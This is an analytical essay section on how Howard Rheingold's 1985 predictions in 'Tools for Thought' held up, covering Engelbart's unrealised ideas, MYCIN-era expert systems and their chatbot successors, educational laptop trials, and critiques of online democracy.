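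Rheingold was more cheerful, and in 1996 he saw publishing as the web's real power. After leaving HotWired he spent a year running his own site as writer, editor, publisher and art director, and he remembered its amateurism as "intoxicating". He had left HotWired because its founder wanted to extend the magazine's broadcast model to the web, while Rheingold wanted readers to take part. At a meeting in 1994 somebody suggested giving subscribers free web pages, but neither man took up the idea. GeoCities built a business on it, and Yahoo bought the company in 1999 for more than $3 billion. So plenty of readers did want to be authors when they were given a page, even if most people never asked for one.

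In the same discussion, a WELL member asked how the electronic book devices of 2000 compared with the Dynabook. Rheingold hadn't tried any. Working from memory, he described the Dynabook as a book-sized machine with a sharp color screen, a powerful processor and fast wireless access, and thought the best laptops were "slightly larger versions". That was fair for the hardware, and tablets later matched its size. But he didn't mention that Kay wanted people to write their own programs on the Dynabook. When Apple released the iPad in 2010, it barred most apps that would have let people do so. Apple later relaxed its rules, but most people still use tablets to run programs others have written.

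### What Engelbart thought was missing

Engelbart wanted much more than an edit button. Apart from his interview for the afterword, he gave a public talk at Stanford about what was missing in December 1998, thirty years to the day after he first demonstrated NLS, and returned to the subject in a series of seminars there in early 2000. *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999) contains a transcript of the 1998 talk, in which he shared the stage with Jeff Ruilifson, who had helped build NLS.

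The first thing Engelbart missed in the web was what he called a dynamic knowledge repository, something like a handbook that a group constantly revises so that anyone can look up the current state of a subject without waiting years for the next textbook. Wikipedia, which opened two years later, comes close to this for general knowledge. But Engelbart was thinking more of organizations, and wanted each to keep track of its own work as well as the outside world. His laboratory had done this by using NLS to record the building of NLS. Open-source programmers now do much the same on GitHub, but few companies seem to keep their internal handbooks up to date.

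He also wanted an "open hyperdocument system", with shared standards for documents that could grow richer over time and several kinds of interface to the same material. Beginners would get a simple interface and experts a larger vocabulary of commands. Ruilifson recalled that the 1968 version had 512 single-keystroke commands and that people who used it twelve or fourteen hours a day knew them all. He thought designing for ease of use had "just ruined innovation in this whole field", and the audience applauded.

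The web adopted a simpler interface, probably for a good reason. It needed casual visitors in order to spread, and a command set worth learning for someone who uses it all day is useless to a visitor who stays for two minutes. Engelbart's plan allowed for both kinds of interface, since the simple one would have ignored whatever it couldn't handle, but the expert version has survived mainly in programmers' text editors.

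Engelbart thought the largest gap lay outside the software. He argued that a new tool makes little difference until people change their habits, language and procedures to suit it, and that hardly anyone was working on this systematically. He wanted teams to try out new tools and new ways of working together on real projects. Rulifson said the hope was that doubling a team from ten people to twenty would triple what it could do. Neither man gave measurements to support this, from NLS or anything else, and Rulifson admitted that companies had been hard to recruit. The theory may be right, but by 1998 nobody had run the experiment that Engelbart had been asking for since the 1960s.

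## What Rheingold said went wrong: expert systems, schools and public debate

On The WELL in October 2000, Hafner asked Rheingold where the opening paragraphs of the 1985 book had been most off-base. Rheingold told Castellani and colleagues that he had done better in those paragraphs than in some other places. He said the chapter on expert systems was "way off" and that he had been too enthusiastic about computers in schools. He also admitted he was still somewhat overoptimistic about people deciding for themselves what the technology would become.

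### How an expert system was built

In chapter 13, Rheingold explains that an expert system had three parts: a store of facts about one narrow subject, a set of rules for reasoning about them, and a way of explaining its conclusions to the user. A knowledge engineer interviewed a human specialist, turned the answers into rules and tried the program on real cases. When the specialist disagreed with a result, the program listed the rules and facts it had used, and the engineer and specialist looked for the faulty one. They repeated this until the specialist nearly always agreed with the program's results.

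Rheingold's main example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria behind serious infections and choose an antibiotic. One of its about 500 rules was, in plain English, that if an organism is rod-shaped and gram-negative and grows without oxygen, there is fairly good evidence (0.6 on a scale up to 1) that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backward from the possible diagnoses to the questions it needed to ask. The program without its medical knowledge was called EMYCIN, and other researchers filled it with rules about lung disease.

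Rules of thumb seemed necessary because checking every possibility takes too long. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 1.5 million possible sequences of four moves and over 2 trillion of eight. A chess master ignores nearly all of them, which Rheingold calls the vital trick that had eluded AI researchers. He notes that nobody had produced an unbeatable chess program after 25 years of trying.

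In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining some 200 million positions a second, though grandmasters had helped tune how it evaluated them. Rheingold's company, Electric Minds, ran an online community for IBM around the match, and he described that community to Castellani and colleagues as his company's first big success.

The chapter's best evidence for expert systems is a Stanford experiment in which eight outside specialists reviewed treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing which came from MYCIN and which from doctors. The specialists rated MYCIN highest, but by a small margin. In the results published in 1979, they judged its treatments favorably 65 percent of the time, against 62.5 percent for the best of the Stanford faculty. Rheingold also writes that doctors who used MYCIN made accurate diagnoses more often than before.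 This experiment can't show that, because it compared MYCIN with doctors who weren't using it.

### What Barr hoped for

Rheingold opens the chapter with an invented story. A six-year-old girl lies in a coma in a small southwestern town, and neither her doctor nor the local pathologist recognizes the infection. They dial the expert system MYCIN from a community college, answer its questions and save her. The questions in the story came from a real consultation. Rheingold thought software could make scarce medical expertise available at an "absurdly low" cost per patient, perhaps even in countries with few doctors.

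Barr hoped for a lot more than that. He expected intelligent systems to someday know more than any individual about what was going on in a corporation or a city, and to explain to each person their part in it. He dreamed of a program expert in helping people agree, which he thought diplomats and arms negotiators might use.

Specialists disagree, so a program that agrees with one may look wrong to another. Barr therefore wanted the program to keep a record of past decisions and disputes. It would first help two people find where they agreed, then locate the exact point of disagreement. Often they would discover that they had been using a word in different senses or had different goals. They could then decide that one of them was wrong, look for an experiment to settle the matter, or wait for new knowledge.

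Barr was more careful about how the technology would reach the public. He wrote that products that fit into people's lives were a long way from the laboratory and hard even to imagine. He retold a story about Vladimir Zworykin, a pioneer of television, who had expected medical students to use it to watch operations.

### Why the chapter was "way off"

Rheingold had admitted this mistake well before the afterword. In December 1995 he told readers of his site's log not to worry that he would get cocky over a successful chapter, because the next one would be about expert systems. Two months later he wrote that the expert systems chapter had "missed the boat the real future happened to be on". His lesson was "Look past the nomenclature."

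By 2000 Teknowledge, which Rheingold describes as the first company in the expert systems business, had about 50 employees and annual revenue of $12 million. Most of the other companies had disappeared, and many of the survivors had moved into electronic commerce. Rheingold told Castellani and colleagues that descendants of the 1980s systems were still used in specialized fields, but that "the widespread mediation of human expertise through software never came about".

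Rheingold said Barr gave the reasons in the afterword, but didn't repeat them himself. The usual explanation is that rules were slow to extract and expensive to maintain. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each computer order, was one of the field's great successes. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and its maintainers had to change roughly half of them every year. Expert systems also lacked the common sense to handle cases outside their rules. MYCIN never went into routine use, partly because doctors had to type in all the information it needed.

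Still, Rheingold's verdict in 2000 was a little harsh. Millions of Americans were already doing their taxes with programs like TurboTax, which select questions based on earlier answers and apply rules written by specialists. Such programs are close to expert systems, and Rheingold might have counted them if he had followed his own advice about names. Tax suits the method unusually well because legislators have already written down most of the rules.

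### The experts that did arrive

Chatbots built on large language models, which give the public advice on almost anything, became common after 2022. A language model learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and it picks up medicine, law and plumbing because people have written about them. Nobody has to interview a specialist and write out the rules, but companies do pay specialists to write and grade answers later in training, which is knowledge engineering of a sort. Hundreds of millions of people now use these chatbots, though not only for advice, and no expert system ever had as many users.

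The chapter was right about what people would want but wrong about the technique and the date. Barr said only "someday", but by the end-of-century limit he was more than twenty years early. Today's systems also lack MYCIN's ability to list the rules that produced an answer. A language model can give reasons, often good ones, but they may not be how it arrived at the answer. Rheingold's warning that people give a computer's recommendation too much weight simply because it comes from a computer applies at least as well now.

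Whether a person with an expert program does better than the program alone is also less clear than Rheingold thought. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave difficult written cases to 50 doctors and let half of them use GPT-4, a model from 2023. Those doctors scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. This is some evidence against the idea of a mind amplifier, although the doctors had little practice with the program and might have learned when to trust it if they had had more.

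Barr's assistant for reaching agreement has a successor as well. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a system that reads people's written opinions on a political question, drafts a statement for the group and revises it after their criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. But the system is designed to produce wording that most members will endorse, whereas Barr wanted to find out exactly why two people disagreed. A group can endorse a statement without learning why its members disagree, so that harder part of Barr's idea is still mostly untested.

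The book's first page says that a machine will not replace the human mind, "at least not in the foreseeable future". That prediction was safe until 2000. Rheingold is less sure about the long run in chapter 13. He suggests that the partnership between people and computers might last only a few generations before the machines move ahead, and that even the boldest AI pundits might be underestimating the next fifty or hundred years. Forty years later, AI systems write software and prove new theorems with little help, so the statement on the first page needs more defense than it did. His closest argument for it is that copying what brains do would seem to take absurd amounts of computing power, but technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing power.

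### Computers in schools

In the opening of the 1985 book, Rheingold promised that our lives would change dramatically once the new machines reached "our homes, offices, and schools", and that people would learn differently. On The WELL, he said the personal computer revolution in education had failed. He blamed poor hardware and software, but also what enthusiasts like himself had "left out of the equation": technical support, trained teachers, research on teaching with computers, and efforts to spread the methods that worked. He told Castellani and colleagues that he saw similar "magical thinking" in the campaign to wire classrooms to the internet.

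Rheingold was right to be suspicious. The share of American public schools with internet access rose from 35 percent in 1994 to 98 percent in 2000, helped by a large federal subsidy. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan studied the subsidy in California and found that it had connected many more classrooms but had no measurable effect on test scores.

Peru provided a better test. One Laptop per Child, a nonprofit founded in 2005, designed a small, cheap laptop for children in poor countries. Kay supported the project, and the laptop came with Etoys, a programming system from his research group, which made it about as close to a Dynabook as anything a government has bought in bulk. Peru bought more than 800,000. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) compared 319 rural primary schools that had been randomly assigned either to receive the laptops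 or to go without. The laptops raised the number of computers from about one for every eight pupils to slightly more than one each. After about fifteen months, pupils in the schools with laptops were no better at mathematics or reading than pupils in the other schools, though they did a little better on some tests of general reasoning.

In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cristia and other researchers later followed 531 schools through ten years of official records and found that the laptops had no significant effect on academic performance, finishing school or going to university. The pupils became better at using computers. The teachers had received some training, but their digital skills had not improved and they made little use of the laptops in class.

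This result is what one would expect from Rheingold's list, and because assignment was random, it is strong evidence that handing out computers is not enough. It doesn't show that supplying the missing items would have fixed the problem, since no group of schools received laptops with much better training and support. Some teachers did get training, but it seems to have made very little difference.

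The software may matter more. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education?*, used a lottery to offer some of 619 pupils in Delhi free places at after-school centers, where a program adjusted its lessons to each pupil's level. In less than five months, the winners gained 0.37 standard deviations more in mathematics than the losers, a large gain for so short a time. The centers also had human tutors, so the program may not account for all of it. The 1985 book describes a similar system, which Barr helped build as a young programmer at Stanford. It taught beginners to program by treating each error as a clue to what they hadn't understood.

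### Who decides what to trust to machines

The chapter on expert systems quotes the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who said in 1983 that the idea of capturing the essence of a wise teacher by observing her was "simply absurd". In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. Barr disagreed with him about what was possible but shared his ethical concerns.

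At the end of the book, Rheingold returns to Weizenbaum, who argued that computers embody the most machine-like part of human nature and were already taking over the management of civilization. Weizenbaum wanted people to see, before they handed over more decisions, that it was a terrible mistake to think every human problem is computable. Rheingold answers that people must decide which tasks to entrust to machines. He says they must make some of these decisions soon, "while the technology is still young", and that as many citizens as possible must take part, "not just the experts".

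In April 1996 he thought this passage had become even more urgent. By October 2000 he was less hopeful, because he saw little broad, critical discussion of technology between uncritical enthusiasm and total rejection. He still kept some of his optimism, because the alternative seemed to him to be fatalism. In an essay reprinted in the blog post *thinking about thinking about* (2012), Rheingold says that people don't yet know how to make decisions about technology and need thinkers of the caliber of Descartes and Newton to find a method. The 1985 book doesn't offer a method either, though it tells citizens to decide.

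Governments have made a few such decisions. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile, and since 2018 European Union law has given people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made by a machine alone. Rheingold was asking for rules like these, although specialists did most of the drafting. The public had much less say in the largest step so far, when companies released chatbots to hundreds of millions of people before most of the debate took place.

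### Fernback and Thompson's criticism

Rheingold's other second thoughts in the interview were mostly about *The Virtual Community*, which MIT Press was about to reissue, and not about *Tools for Thought*. He told Castellani and colleagues that "the new chapter" showed how critical he had become of his own optimism, apparently meaning the chapter added to *The Virtual Community*. The two books are easy to confuse here because in both he hoped that networks would give ordinary people more power.

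Jan Fernback and Brad Thompson's criticism, in a 1995 conference paper, did the most to change his mind. They argued that cost and a lack of skill or time would keep many people off the networks, leaving mostly educated, well-off people online. Those people would gather by interest and meet fewer people who disagreed with them. Leaving an online group might be as easy as changing the television channel, whereas neighbors have to settle their conflicts or go through the upheaval of moving. They also pointed out that America Online had closed subscribers' accounts over alleged crimes without waiting for a court. Their bleakest prediction, which Elon University includes in its collection of early forecasts about the internet, was that online debate would "serve a cathartic role", letting people feel involved without really taking part.

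Rheingold put a shortened version of the paper on his site and answered it in a 1995 newspaper column, *Are Virtual Communities Harmful to Civil Society?* He called the paper the best critique he had found but said its conclusion was wrong, because there was still time to prove the medium's democratic potential "by using it properly". He added that this often meant switching off the computer to visit a friend or attend a meeting. His answer is more of a hope than a rebuttal, and it concedes a good deal, because Fernback and Thompson doubted that talking online would lead people to do such things.

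The evidence since then is mixed on whether online politics leads people to act or only to feel involved. A Facebook campaign to save Darfur attracted more than a million members, but in 2014 the sociologist Kevin Lewis and two colleagues found that 99.76 percent of them had never donated through it and 72 percent had recruited nobody. But the Women's March of January 2017 grew out of Facebook posts, and several million Americans turned up in person. The fear about like-minded groups was probably exaggerated, at least for news. In 2011 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that Americans' online news audiences were less divided by politics than their families, neighborhoods or workplaces.

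### From tools to skills

Rheingold described the main change in his own writing as "a more meticulous emphasis on human agency". A tool makes certain things possible, but people have to learn to do them together. "The tool is not the task," he told Castellani and colleagues, adding that he hadn't been clear enough about this in 1993. He made a similar point in 1985, writing on the first page of *Tools for Thought* that the outcome depends on what people choose to do with the machines, but he didn't ask there how they would learn to choose well.

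By 2000 he had some experience of how hard that was. The members of Electric Minds kept their community going after the company failed, and he concluded from their efforts that online discussion among people who never meet is a poor way to write a constitution. In Castellani and colleagues he also said that the proportion of people who care about "meaningful discourse" will probably never be large. He listed several worthy projects, such as Minnesota E-Democracy, which brought candidates and voters together online, but he believed the odds were "AGAINST a widespread and intelligent use of the new medium". He still planned to keep arguing for such use while there was any chance of influencing the outcome.

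Rheingold's remedy was teaching. He reminded Castellani and colleagues that training was an essential part of Engelbart's 1962 plan, and he saw a clue to what was wrong in the fact that people now treated it as an add-on. A whole chapter of *Tools for Thought* is based on the same plan, so by 1985 he had already come across one of the things he later said enthusiasts had left out of schools.

He followed this up in *Net Smart* (2012), a book about the skills people need online, including paying attention, working together and what he called "crap detection". There is some evidence that schools can teach crap detection. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested six lessons that taught American high school students to leave an unfamiliar website and check what others said about it. Among 499 students, those who took the lessons became better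 at judging sources than those in ordinary classes. However, few of them became very good at it, and students who do well on a school test may not remember to check sources at home.
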